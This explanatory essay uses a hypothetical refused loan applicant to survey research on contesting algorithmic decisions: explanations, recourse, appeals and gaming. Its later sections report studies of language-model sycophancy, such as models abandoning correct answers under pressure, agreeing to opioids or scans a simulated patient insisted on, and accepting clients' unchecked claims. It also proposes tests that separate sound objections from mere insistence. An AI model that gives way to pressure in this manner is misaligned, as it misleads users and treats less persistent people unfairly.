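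In Freedman and colleagues' *Argumentative large language models* (2024), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and estimates their strength, and a separate calculation then determines the result. A person who disagrees with an argument can challenge it and see whether the result changes. The strength estimates come from the language model, so people would need to be able to challenge those as well.

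Experiments on interactive explanations have mostly tested simpler tools. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a university. One group saw only a list of the inputs. Others browsed fixed examples or changed an applicant's details and watched the decision change, with or without a chart of how the inputs added up. Everyone then answered 12 questions. The averages, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model, were roughly:

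| What people could use | Correct answers | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs only | 4.6 | |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed examples and chart | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable details | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable details and chart | 7.5 | 7.1 |

People who could adjust the details got about two more answers right than those with fixed examples, but took nearly five minutes longer. Even the best group missed more than a third of the questions. None of the tools changed how much people trusted the algorithm, perhaps because some participants had concerns that adjusting the details can't address. One wanted to make their case directly to an admissions officer, and another doubted that a computer could take exceptions into account.

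One problem with such comparisons is that people who can adjust the details also see more information, because they can look up the decision for any applicant they like while the others see a fixed selection. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of control from that of information in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, published in April 2026. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 64 students, mostly from technical subjects, studied a model with unnamed inputs. All of them could request as many counterfactuals as they wanted. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that changed at random, and a third used sliders to control which inputs the counterfactuals would alter.

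The groups understood the model about equally well, with average scores between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10. The students with sliders explored more than those with fixed settings, but they found the task more demanding and frustrating and rated their own understanding lower.

So control over the settings doesn't seem to teach people much when everyone can get the same information. But the study was small, and most students did well, which left little room for any tool to show an advantage. The result also doesn't count against letting Ana ask questions, because she would be asking for the extra information that complicates the comparison for researchers.

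Kölmel and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. In a 2022 study, an interactive display made people more satisfied but didn't improve their understanding. In a 2025 study, counterfactuals that responded to users' feedback improved both satisfaction and understanding. Participants in Cheng's experiment and the Karlsruhe one had no conversation and no false record to find. The Karlsruhe platform has a chat function, but the researchers didn't use it.

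### Who stands behind the dialogue

A chatbot can imitate accountability without providing any. Ana's lender could give her a program that patiently explains the score, agrees that the missed payment looks wrong and apologises without changing anything. She would get answers, but nobody with any power would have heard her. This could be worse than a letter. In the Dublin experiment, people who received an explanation were less inclined to appeal, and a friendly conversation might well have a stronger effect. Ana might also reasonably believe she had already complained.

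In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) conclude that people need a way to contest a decision and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation. They describe a survey of 519 social media users about content removal. Some platforms had no review process, and many of the 230 people who appealed had problems such as a lack of instructions or no reply. Lyons and colleagues also studied 65 responses to the Australian government's proposed ethics framework for AI. They found that respondents generally thought contesting an algorithm's decision required the same processes as contesting a person's.

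The objection is correct about a chatbot on its own. But a call-centre worker with a script and no authority is no better, so the problem is the lack of authority, not the software. A program can reasonably record Ana's objection, ask for the bank statement and recalculate her score at any hour. The lender must then treat the program's statements as its own. If the program tells Ana that the entry is false, a member of staff should confirm the correction or explain within a few days why the lender disagrees.

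That person needs the power to correct the file and reverse the refusal, and should have to answer every open argument in writing. Argument D needs somebody else, because a caseworker can remove a false entry but probably can't decide that the score should ignore moves by people who fled violence. That objection has to reach whoever is responsible for the rule, and in a large organisation even the staff may not know who that is. Researchers on Making Systems Answer, a University of Edinburgh project that addresses this problem, designed a prototype dialogue agent to help the people responsible for a system answer to those it affects when the structure of their organisation gets in the way. Used like this, the chatbot helps people reach those responsible without replacing them.

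If the reviewer works for the lender, the lender is still judging its own decision. Lyons and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who doubts that a company will provide a fair process when its interests differ from those of its users. Ana therefore also needs a forum outside the company, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. That forum should have access to the same record of arguments and commitments as she and the lender do, so that she doesn't have to start again. A regulator could also ask the lender how many refusals it upheld last year while an objection was still unanswered.

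## What can a person's reply change?

A lender could answer everything Ana writes and still leave her file, its rule and its decision as they were. Her reply could change a fact in her file, the way a reviewer applies the criteria to her, the rule for all applicants, or what she does next. Someone different has to act in each case, and the results differ too:

| What changes | How | Score | Pass mark | Result |
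|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The lender deletes the false missed payment | 49 | 50 | Refused |
| The reasons in her case | A reviewer credits her with four years at her address | 64 | 50 | Approved |
| The rule for everyone | The lender lowers the pass mark | 49 | 45 | Approved |
| Her own situation | Ana earns €50 more a month | 50 | 50 | Approved |

The last three rows assume that the lender has already corrected her file.

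### The file, the criteria and the rule

Correcting a fact takes evidence but no judgement about lending. Somebody deletes the false entry, the computer recalculates the score, and Ana's total rises by ten points. The correction also has to reach the credit agency that supplied the entry. Otherwise the next lender will receive the same false record, and Ana's own lender may import it again when she reapplies. If several applicants report the same kind of error, the lender should check other files from that agency.

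Ana's objection about her move doesn't dispute any fact, so a reviewer who accepts it must decide what to use instead of her one year at the address. Leaving the address out of the sum would lower her score to 44, because the rule adds points for time at an address and never subtracts any for a short stay. The reviewer could instead treat her address as unknown and credit her with the average of four years, which gives 44 + 20 = 64. With a corrected file, she would need only 1.2 years to pass, so almost any reasonable substitute would be enough. The reviewer should still record the figure and the reason for it, or the next applicant who fled violence may be given a different figure.

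A lender that counted the harm of wrongful refusals might lower the pass mark to 45, which would also get Ana her loan. But everyone else with 45 to 49 points would get one too, whatever their reason for moving, and someone who fled violence and scored 44 would still fail. A lower pass mark answers the objection that the lender is too strict, whereas Ana's objection is that it misjudges people like her. An optional question on the application form would fit her objection better, because anyone who had moved to escape violence could say so and receive the average for their address without having to persuade a reviewer.

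A single applicant rarely has the evidence to change a rule. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) describes how workers for Shipt, an American grocery delivery service, gathered evidence together after the company replaced a pay formula they could follow with an opaque one. They sent anonymous screenshots of their pay histories to an outside tool, which combined them to show how pay had changed. Refused applicants could pool their letters in the same way, perhaps through a debt adviser.

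### What Ana would have to do

The last row of the table asks nothing of the lender. Computer scientists call this kind of change recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as a person's ability to obtain the outcome she wants from a fixed model. Their program finds the cheapest way to do so:

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

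Here x is Ana's file, a is a change to it, f is the lender's rule, and A(x) is the set of changes she could make. For example, time at an address can only increase, and nobody can undo a payment they really missed. The counterfactual method described earlier has no such set, so it may suggest a change the applicant can't make. If no possible change would lead to approval, Ustun and colleagues' program proves this, at least for models that add up points, like the one used for Ana. The lender then knows that it is refusing someone who can do nothing about it.

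One way to measure how hard a change would be is by how far the person would have to move up the ranking of applicants. Suppose the false entry is still on file, and Ana ranks above 40% of applicants on income and 25% on time at her address.

- Earning €2,750 would put her above 65% on income, a move of 25 percentage points.
- Staying for 3.2 years would put her above 52% on residence, a move of 27 points.
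- Earning €2,500 and staying for two years would put her above 55% and 38%, moves of 15 and 13 points.

This measure counts only the largest move, so it rates the third option as by far the easiest, even though Ana would have to do both things. Ustun and colleagues use it to compare models. For advising individuals, they prefer a measure that treats a rise as harder for someone who already ranks high. By default, both measures treat an equal move in the ranking as equally difficult for every input. Neither can account for the danger Ana might face by staying at her address.

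Ana could supply that information herself. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that lets people add and remove constraints while they explore what would change a decision. It also mentions a 2025 program by Fragkathoulas and Pitoura that updates its suggestions when someone changes what they consider feasible. Ana could rule out staying where she is and see which options remained, without telling the lender why.

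Even with the right constraints, recourse puts the burden of change on her, because its definition holds the model fixed. A lender that offered her recourse before checking her file would be asking her to earn an extra €550 a month, instead of €50, because of somebody else's mistake. Recourse also gives her no way to argue that the address shouldn't count. And if the lender raises its pass mark while she is saving or waiting, she may do everything it asked and still be refused.

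Ustun and colleagues show that the lender's choices determine how heavy this burden is. They trained several versions of a model on data from 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that reduces the number of inputs. The setting barely affected accuracy, but in the versions with fewer inputs, some people had no recourse, and the median change needed by those who did rose from 20 to 39 percentile points. These people had no recourse because one input recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A developer could replace it with an input for recent defaults, so that people could eventually recover.

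Another experiment left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost of recourse for young adults was then 66 percentile points, compared with 14 when the data included them. By requiring such audits, a regulator would put some of the burden back on the lender, which seems right, since an applicant can't choose the training data.

Recourse can also hurt the person who uses it. If Ana raised her score without becoming more able to repay, she might get a loan she couldn't afford. Ustun and colleagues suggest offering only changes that are likely to improve both the prediction and repayment.

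### Teaching a model from objections

Ana's lender can edit its formula by hand. A learned model may have no single number that determines how it treats recent moves, so researchers have looked for ways to train a model on people's objections.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives an example of why this could be useful. A model was built to decide which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because patients with asthma in the training data had done well, which was due to the better care hospitals had given them. A developer who looked only at the model's accuracy on similar data would see nothing wrong, but a doctor who saw asthma listed as lowering the risk would object immediately.

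EluciDebug, an early system for collecting such objections, sorted messages by topic. It showed people which words had led to each prediction and let them correct the prediction or change how much a word counted. Kulesza and colleagues, who designed it, called this explanatory debugging. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (2015) reports that it increased people's understanding of the system by 52%, and that people corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as with a traditional system. The traditional system had neither the explanations nor the controls over words, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

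Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting later developed a general version called explanatory interactive learning. The model shows a prediction and its reasons, and a person corrects either. As *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) points out in summarizing the idea, the interesting case is a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons. The answer needs no correction, so the person has to correct the explanation. One way to give the model this correction is to copy the example several times, changing the irrelevant input but keeping the right answer. A reviewer could copy Ana's file with zero, three and eight years at her address and mark every copy "approve".

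Ross and colleagues build the correction into the training instead. Training a model means adjusting its weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Theirs has three parts:

loss = answers + λ₁ × reasons + λ₂ × size

answers = − sum over n and k of [ y(n,k) × log ŷ(n,k) ]

reasons = sum over n and d of [ A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) ( sum over k of log ŷ(n,k) ) ]²

size = sum over i of θ(i)²

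The letters n, k and d index the examples, the possible answers and the inputs. In the first part, y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the model gives to each answer, so confident mistakes increase the loss. In the second part, A is 1 wherever a person has marked an input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in an input, so this part penalizes the model for relying on anything a person has marked. The third part is a standard penalty on large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

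To test this, the researchers took a well-known collection of handwritten digits and added a grey square to a corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit. In the test images, it was random. An ordinary network learned to use the squares, and correctly identified 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images returned to about 96%, the same as for a network trained and tested without squares.

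People may not have to mark every example. In a simpler experiment with small coloured images, marking 50 of them (0.2% of the collection) was enough to switch the network from one rule to another, as long as every round of training included some marked images.

In lending, the method has a limit that doesn't show up in the example with the digits. A formula like the one Ana's lender uses gives the address the same weight for every applicant. If a reviewer marked the address as irrelevant for Ana, training would lower that weight for everyone. A more flexible model could ignore the address for some people and not others, but only if its inputs distinguished them, because two applicants with identical entries always get the same score. However much feedback the lender collects, its model can't make an exception for people who fled violence without an input that identifies them.

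*Talking Back* (2025) suggests a way to find out when such an input is missing. Frank, a system discussed in the paper, challenges its user when two similar examples have different labels. The paper proposes letting the user reply with the difference between them. If a reviewer approved Ana and refused someone with the same entries, the program would prompt the reviewer for the reason. The reviewer would answer that Ana fled a violent home, and the lender would then know what to add to its form.

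The lender also has to decide whose objections to use. Applicants have an interest in marking whatever lowered their score as irrelevant, including payments they really missed. If the lender trained directly on these marks, the model would soon ignore useful information. The penalty used by Ross and colleagues allows for honest mistakes because it discourages the use of an input without forbidding it, but someone still has to judge the objections before training.

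Recent work suggests that people may find it easier to correct a system than to correct it well. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system collaborative physical tasks by demonstrating and describing them, then corrected what it had learned. Eighteen of them found the system easy to correct. Their feedback made the resulting programs 16.68% more complete on average, but the 6.87% gain in correctness could have been due to chance. Most participants had time for only one round of feedback, so more rounds might have helped.

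### Explanations with and without a chance to respond

EluciDebug combined explanations with feedback. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that varied them independently, each with 180 people recruited online. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball", and reviewed a model's predictions for 20 emails. Half saw an explanation that highlighted the three words that most influenced each prediction. Participants also differed in the feedback they could give the model: none, whether each prediction was right, or which three words it should have used. This made six groups of about 30 in each experiment.

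The first experiment used a weak model, trained on 16 emails and right about 76.5% of the time. The second used a stronger model, trained on 200 emails and right 94.4% of the time. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the model would learn from it after the 20 emails. But they applied the feedback only after the study, so differences in people's opinions couldn't come from how well the model had learned.

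With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. These two separate effects add up, so people who saw explanations but couldn't respond had the worst experience. However, the experiment didn't show that explanations were more frustrating for people who couldn't respond than for people who could. The comments also suggest that people were mainly annoyed by the model's poor quality, which the explanations had revealed. Among those who saw explanations, 81% thought the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't.

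With the strong model, people were less frustrated overall, and neither explanations nor feedback clearly changed that. The explanations showed that this model mostly used sensible words, and 80% of the people who saw them thought it was good enough, compared with 65% of those who didn't. But people who were asked which words mattered without being shown the model's own words trusted it less than people who were neither asked nor given explanations. People may not want to do detailed work for a system when they can't see what is wrong with it.

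Many participants also expected the model to get better, whatever they had done. In the first experiment, the shares were:

| What people could tell the model | Expected it to improve |
|---|---|
| Which words to use | 76% |
| Whether a prediction was right | 59% |
| Nothing | 47% |

Of the 60 people who gave no feedback, only 13% explained correctly that the model had nothing to learn from. The researchers suspected that explanations would encourage this mistake, since people who can explain their errors usually learn from them, but explanations made no difference. An applicant who reads a clear account of an error in her file might assume that the lender is already fixing it. The letter should tell her whether anything will happen if she doesn't write back.

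People's feedback was useful, at least to the weak model. When the researchers applied it, average accuracy changed as follows:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After people marked predictions right or wrong | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After people named the important words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Feedback from people who had seen explanations was no better than feedback from people who hadn't. This result may not apply to Ana, because the participants could read the whole email and nearly all of them knew the right answer, while Ana can't see her file. Without an explanation, she could only write that she disagrees. She learns from the letter that the lender counted a missed payment, which she knows is false. But if the letter gave no address to write to, she would know the exact mistake and be unable to do anything about it.

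In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025) quote a description of explanation and control as "two sides of the same coin". People who can steer a system understand it better, and those who see how it reached a result may want to correct it. In the paper's small studies of a learning platform that recommends exercises, some teenagers ignored the text explaining the recommendations but wanted a say in which exercises they did.

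The experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues are dated in one respect, because today's language models could sort the emails without any of the training the experiments used. People's expectations may also have changed, since some current systems remember what users tell them. The later studies described here test related ideas but don't repeat the design. The finding that people want a chance to respond is probably the most reliable. In both experiments, every group rated its importance above 6 out of 7 on average.

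### When the reply changes only the explanation

Some systems use a person's reply to improve the explanation but not to change the decision. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes a program that estimates a listener's expertise, attention, mental effort and willingness to cooperate, updates these estimates from the listener's feedback, and chooses what to explain next. If Ana didn't understand what a pass mark was, such a program could explain that first, but her score would still be 39.

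In *Selective Explanations* (2023), Lai and colleagues let people influence which of a model's reasons they saw. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment with 118 people, participants chose the words they considered relevant or criticised the AI's explanations, and the program then favoured reasons that matched their input. In another, with 161 people, the input came from a panel of similar users. The study found evidence that the selected explanations improved people's decisions and made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. People who gave their own input also found the AI more useful, though giving input was more work.

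This result is more encouraging than the experiment described earlier, in which researchers blended people's own criteria into the AI's explanations. Lai and colleagues chose only from the AI's real reasons. They still warn that hiding the rest makes an explanation less faithful, and suggest showing them in grey instead.

One suggestion for refused loan applicants is to ask which inputs a person could change and put those first. This could harm Ana. Nobody can change whether they missed a payment last year, so this order would put the false entry about her last. An applicant needs to see what she can dispute as well as what she can change.

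Interactive explanations can also be hard to use. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied them for programs that interpret images. Users had more control and found relevant information quickly, but the controls created new difficulties. The researchers recommend a carefully chosen starting view and limits on what people can adjust.

### Control that works and control that only feels good

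People seem to value even a little influence over an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result. The amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. This finding is useful for getting a caseworker to use a good score, but it also means a lender could satisfy people by giving them very little real control.

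Research on people affected by the result is more mixed. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Participants considered the outcome fairer when they could correct it, but explaining the outcome alone had mixed effects.

Appeals didn't have the same benefit in a large online experiment on social media moderation that Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios published in 2020. None of the appeal designs they tried made people see the decision as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal. One likely reason is that Lee's groups could change the outcome themselves, whereas an appeal only asks somebody else to change it. People also used their appeals to object to automation and to the purpose of moderation. Restoring a post wouldn't answer those objections, just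 as correcting Ana's file doesn't answer her complaint about the rule.

Lyons and colleagues add that, according to older research on fair procedure, people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. That research concerned human decisions, but it gives the lender a reason to use a reviewer who had no part in the refusal.

People can feel in control even when the controls don't work. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) reports two studies of settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had settings, whether or not the settings did anything. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings worked at random.

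Adenuga and Dodge think such illusions may be acceptable in low-stakes situations, as a supplement to real control. A loan refusal is not a low-stakes situation. A comment box that nobody reads could mislead Ana just as a chatbot with no authority behind it could, and she may even conclude that she explained the mistake badly.

The lender can tell from its records, but not from a satisfaction survey, whether that comment box offers a real review. For each reply, staff can note whether they changed an entry, set aside a criterion or passed an objection to whoever is responsible for the rule. They can also note what the decision would have been without the reply. If a thousand refused applicants have written in and no score has changed, the box doesn't offer a real review, even if people rate it highly.

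## When should the system give way, and when should it hold to its decision?

To be accountable, a lender has to judge what people tell it and give reasons for its answer. It skips that step if it refuses every request or grants every one. If Ana's lender approved everyone who wrote in, Ana would get her loan, but so would someone who wrote only "I disagree". Nobody would have checked the missed payment or considered whether moves like hers should count.

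### Applicants who never complain

If a reviewer accepts that Ana's recent move shouldn't count against her, other applicants who fled violence have the same claim, including those the lender refused last year, because like cases should be treated alike. *The cornerstone of our law* (Foran, 2022) describes this as a background principle in administrative law that helps courts judge whether an official acted reasonably.

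*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* points out that the principle gives no guidance until somebody says which similarities matter. Ana resembles a tenant whose landlord sold the flat, because both had to move. She also resembles someone who left for a better job, because both have been at their address for a year. Who else should get the same treatment as Ana depends on the reason the reviewer records. If the reason is that a forced move is no evidence about repayment, the tenant should get it and the job-mover shouldn't. If the reason is that nobody should lose points for escaping danger, neither of them should.

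*Precedent and Fairness* (Perry, 2023) argues that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly. A lender might say that it refused the others and must in fairness refuse Ana too. But if the earlier refusals were mistakes, another would help nobody, and the lender should reopen them.

The system can't wait for people to challenge its decisions, because many never will. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, the UK government had made 4.2 million initial decisions on one disability benefit by about the end of 2020. Claimants asked it to reconsider 23% of them, and it left the award unchanged in 81% of those cases. Only 379,630 people then appealed, about two for every five requests, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. People with strong cases are presumably more likely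 to persist, so that success rate doesn't apply to those who gave up, but some of them would surely have won.

Telling people about their right to appeal may not be enough to get them to use it. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) describes interviews with 28 American welfare recipients who had lost benefits for breaking work rules. Nearly all thought the penalty was wrong and knew they could appeal, yet welfare recipients rarely use appeal hearings. *Rationing by Inconvenience*, a study of American health insurance, found that patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to appeal.

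The evidence on who wins is less consistent. ScienceBlog's *Insurance Claim Denials Hit Low-Income Patients Hardest* describes a study of more than 51,000 denied insurance claims in which income made a modest difference. Low-income households succeeded about 48% of the time, compared with 52% for those earning over $100,000 (OR Manager, 2025). Minority patients contested fewer denials but won more often, perhaps because they challenged only the clearest mistakes. *Rationing by Inconvenience*, however, found that Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win.

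A lender that corrects only the cases people bring to it will favour applicants who have time, confidence and somebody to help them. Before accepting Ana's argument, the lender should estimate how many applicants would have passed with average points for their address. If it would refuse to make the same concession to all of them because of the cost, it shouldn't make an exception for Ana. If it does accept her argument, it could search its records for those applicants and ask them why they moved.

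### When people know the criteria

A lender may also worry that people will exploit what it tells them. Computer scientists call such exploitation gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, defines it as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give someone an unintended advantage.

Suppose Ben has just moved, earns €2,200 a month and has no missed payments, so he scores 44. The lender looks only at his latest payslip. He works extra shifts for a month, shows an income of €2,500 and scores 50, then returns to his usual hours. The extra shifts raised his score without changing his ability to repay over the next few years.

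Hardt and colleagues model this as a game in two moves. The lender announces a rule f, which gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with file x then chooses the altered file x′ that gives the largest value of:

b × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here b is the value of approval to the applicant and c is the cost of the change. The lender should therefore choose the rule that works best after people respond to it.

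If a loan is worth €300 to each applicant, and the tiring shifts needed to gain each extra point are as bad as losing €25, people will work to raise their scores by up to 12 points. With a pass mark of 50, anyone who normally scores at least 38 can get a loan. The lender could raise the mark to 62, which only people who normally score 50 or more would find worth reaching. But a nurse on fixed hours who scores 55 can't take extra shifts, so the lender would refuse her even though she is a good risk. Others who are already good risks would have to work extra shifts to prove it.

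Keeping the rule secret is the other common defence, especially in credit scoring, but it doesn't work very well. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that people respond to secrecy by trying to learn the hidden rule and game it. People with a paid adviser, or friends who have applied, will probably learn it first. EU law also limits how much a lender can hide to prevent gaming.

It makes more sense to measure something that is harder to fake. If the lender averaged income over a year, Ben's month of extra shifts would add only €25 to the average, or half a point. To gain six points, he would have to earn €300 more every month for the whole year, and that extra income would make it easier for him to repay.

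*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a change that alters the true answer as well as the system's decision. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) studies how to choose criteria when people can either improve or game the system, and will do whichever is easiest. The aim is to approve many good loans and few bad ones. Finding the criteria that approve the most good loans and no bad ones is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large case.

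Removing the false entry from Ana's file makes the file accurate without changing her ability to repay, so it is neither gaming nor improvement. A lender that treated every sudden rise in a score as suspicious would penalise people for correcting its mistakes.

Waiting is harder to classify as improvement or gaming. The lender tells Ana in its letter that about two and a half more months at her address would bring her corrected score to 50. If living somewhere longer makes people more likely to repay, that is advice on how to improve. But if people with steady finances just tend to stay longer at one address, waiting raises her score without lowering her risk, and the lender has advised her to game its rule. The lender can't tell which is true without knowing what causes people to repay.

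The risk of gaming is a good reason to ask for evidence and choose better inputs, but it doesn't justify ignoring an objection. A caseworker can check the objection by asking Ben for twelve payslips or Ana for a bank statement.

### Language models that give in

The formula in Ana's case adds the same points however often she complains. But if a language model reads her reply or advises the caseworker, she might get a different answer just by insisting. Giving way for that reason is a form of sycophancy and would be unfair to less persistent applicants.

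Researchers measure how readily a model gives way by asking it a question, objecting to its answer and asking again. The objection may contain evidence or only express disagreement. They count how often the answer changes and, where there is a right answer, whether the model moves toward it or away from it. Careful experiments also repeat the conversation without the objection, because models sometimes change their answers anyway.

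In 2023 Sharma and colleagues showed that sycophancy was common among commercial assistants and traced it partly to training on human judgements that reward agreement, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version that developers had trained further.

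Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared pressure with evidence. When a model's first answer was right, they suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a note with relevant facts, either as a reference or as something the user thought. The averages over four sets of questions were:

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user made the same point |
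|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The pressure and evidence columns cover different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, both Llama models changed their answers more readily under pressure than after evidence. All four models also gave the same facts less weight when they came from the user, which matters to Ana because she will usually supply the facts.

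Training a model to stand firm can make it less likely to correct its mistakes. After such training, Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note. If a lender trained its model only to resist pressure, the model might also ignore bank statements that contradict its decision.

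These are small models, but the distinction also matters for much stronger ones. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) challenged ten recent models' answers to questions about images. The models gave up right answers in 6 to 73 percent of cases, after allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up right answers least often, but it was also the least likely to correct a wrong one. Grok 4.6 held to right answers about as well and corrected wrong ones considerably more often, so a model can be both firm and open to correction.

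An objection without a reason can also be useful if it makes a model check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models whether they were sure of their answers. One model, Qwen3-4B, had answered 66% of the questions correctly. When it had room for a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, raising its accuracy by 5.7 points. When replies were limited to 96 tokens (a few sentences), its accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

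Lee derives a simple rule from this. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge helps when:

a < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B, challenges do more harm than good when more than about 76% of its initial decisions are right. A lender whose decisions are right 95% of the time would be well above that limit. If its model changed right and wrong decisions at the same rates as Qwen3-4B, challenges to 1,000 decisions would fix about 22 of the 50 wrong ones and make about 129 of the 950 right ones wrong.

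### Moral, medical and legal questions

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven leading models whether someone had acted wrongly in each of 240 short stories. When the user expressed the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without that remark, while Claude Opus 5's rate didn't change. When the user questioned the verdict without offering another, GPT-5 mini's rate shifted by only 4.7 points, and other models' rates shifted most.

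An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts varied between runs than on stories where they never did. This is a serious weakness, because a lender would be most likely to consult a model about borderline cases. But these stories have no certified right answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one.

Medicine provides a clearer standard. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models play an emergency doctor. A simulated patient asked for something that medical guidelines advised against and repeated the request over ten exchanges. The models agreed to brain scans in 44.0% of conversations, antibiotics in 37.9% and opioids in 27.2%. Fear, anecdotes, supposed studies and plain persistence worked about equally well. Two models never gave in and at least one always did. The models date from October 2025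 or earlier, so these averages may be out of date.

A single challenge has less effect than ten. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found that five open models abandoned a correct medical answer 6.99% of the time after one false objection. The rate was 9.01% when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.05% when the user claimed to be a layperson. Citing invented sources in that single objection made the models less likely to give in, apparently because they examined the claim more closely.

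The problem can be harder to see in legal work. *DLawBench* (2026) reports that models advising a simulated client sometimes accepted the client's version of events without checking it and built legal arguments on it. A model helping Ana with her appeal might do the same, and she could lose time on a case that a reviewer would quickly reject.

These experiments suggest that a lender can't assume a model will be firm, or open to evidence, just because another model is. None of them tested decisions about loans or benefits.

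### Comparing sound and empty objections

A lender can test the language model or caseworkers handling its replies by inventing applicants whom a false entry has pushed below the pass mark. Someone like Ana who earned €2,300 a month would fit, because she would score 41 with the missed payment and 51 without it. Half the applicants send a bank statement that proves the payment, and the other half write only that the refusal is unfair and ask the lender to reconsider.

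Nobody could discover the error by rereading the file, so the second letter gives no reason to reverse the refusal. With invented results, the lender might see one of these patterns:

| | Reversed after the bank statement | Reversed after mere insistence |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to reasons | 80% | 10% |
| Defers to whoever objects | 80% | 75% |
| Ignores objections | 10% | 10% |

A lender that looked only at the bank statements couldn't tell the first two apart. The columns differ by 70 points in one case and 5 in the other. With 100 letters of each kind, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

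Two additions would make the test harder to pass by accident. Some applicants should send a statement for the wrong month, to check whether the reviewer reacts to any attachment. Others should send the right statement through a lawyer, to check whether the reviewer gives the same evidence more weight when it comes from someone important.

The lender can also seek more evidence before reversing its decision or refusing to. If Ana denies the missed payment but has no proof, the lender should ask the credit agency for evidence, since the lender has the burden of supporting the entry.

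It also helps to separate the evidence in an appeal from the way the person makes it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models took more agreeable or non-committal positions when they answered a user directly than when they judged the same matter independently. A lender could have one program extract the facts and documents from Ana's letter and another assess them without seeing how upset or insistent she was.

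### Choices without a right answer

The test works because everyone can agree that a bank statement settles whether Ana paid. Nobody can grade an objection to the pass mark that way, because the right mark depends on how heavily harm to applicants should weigh against losses to the lender.

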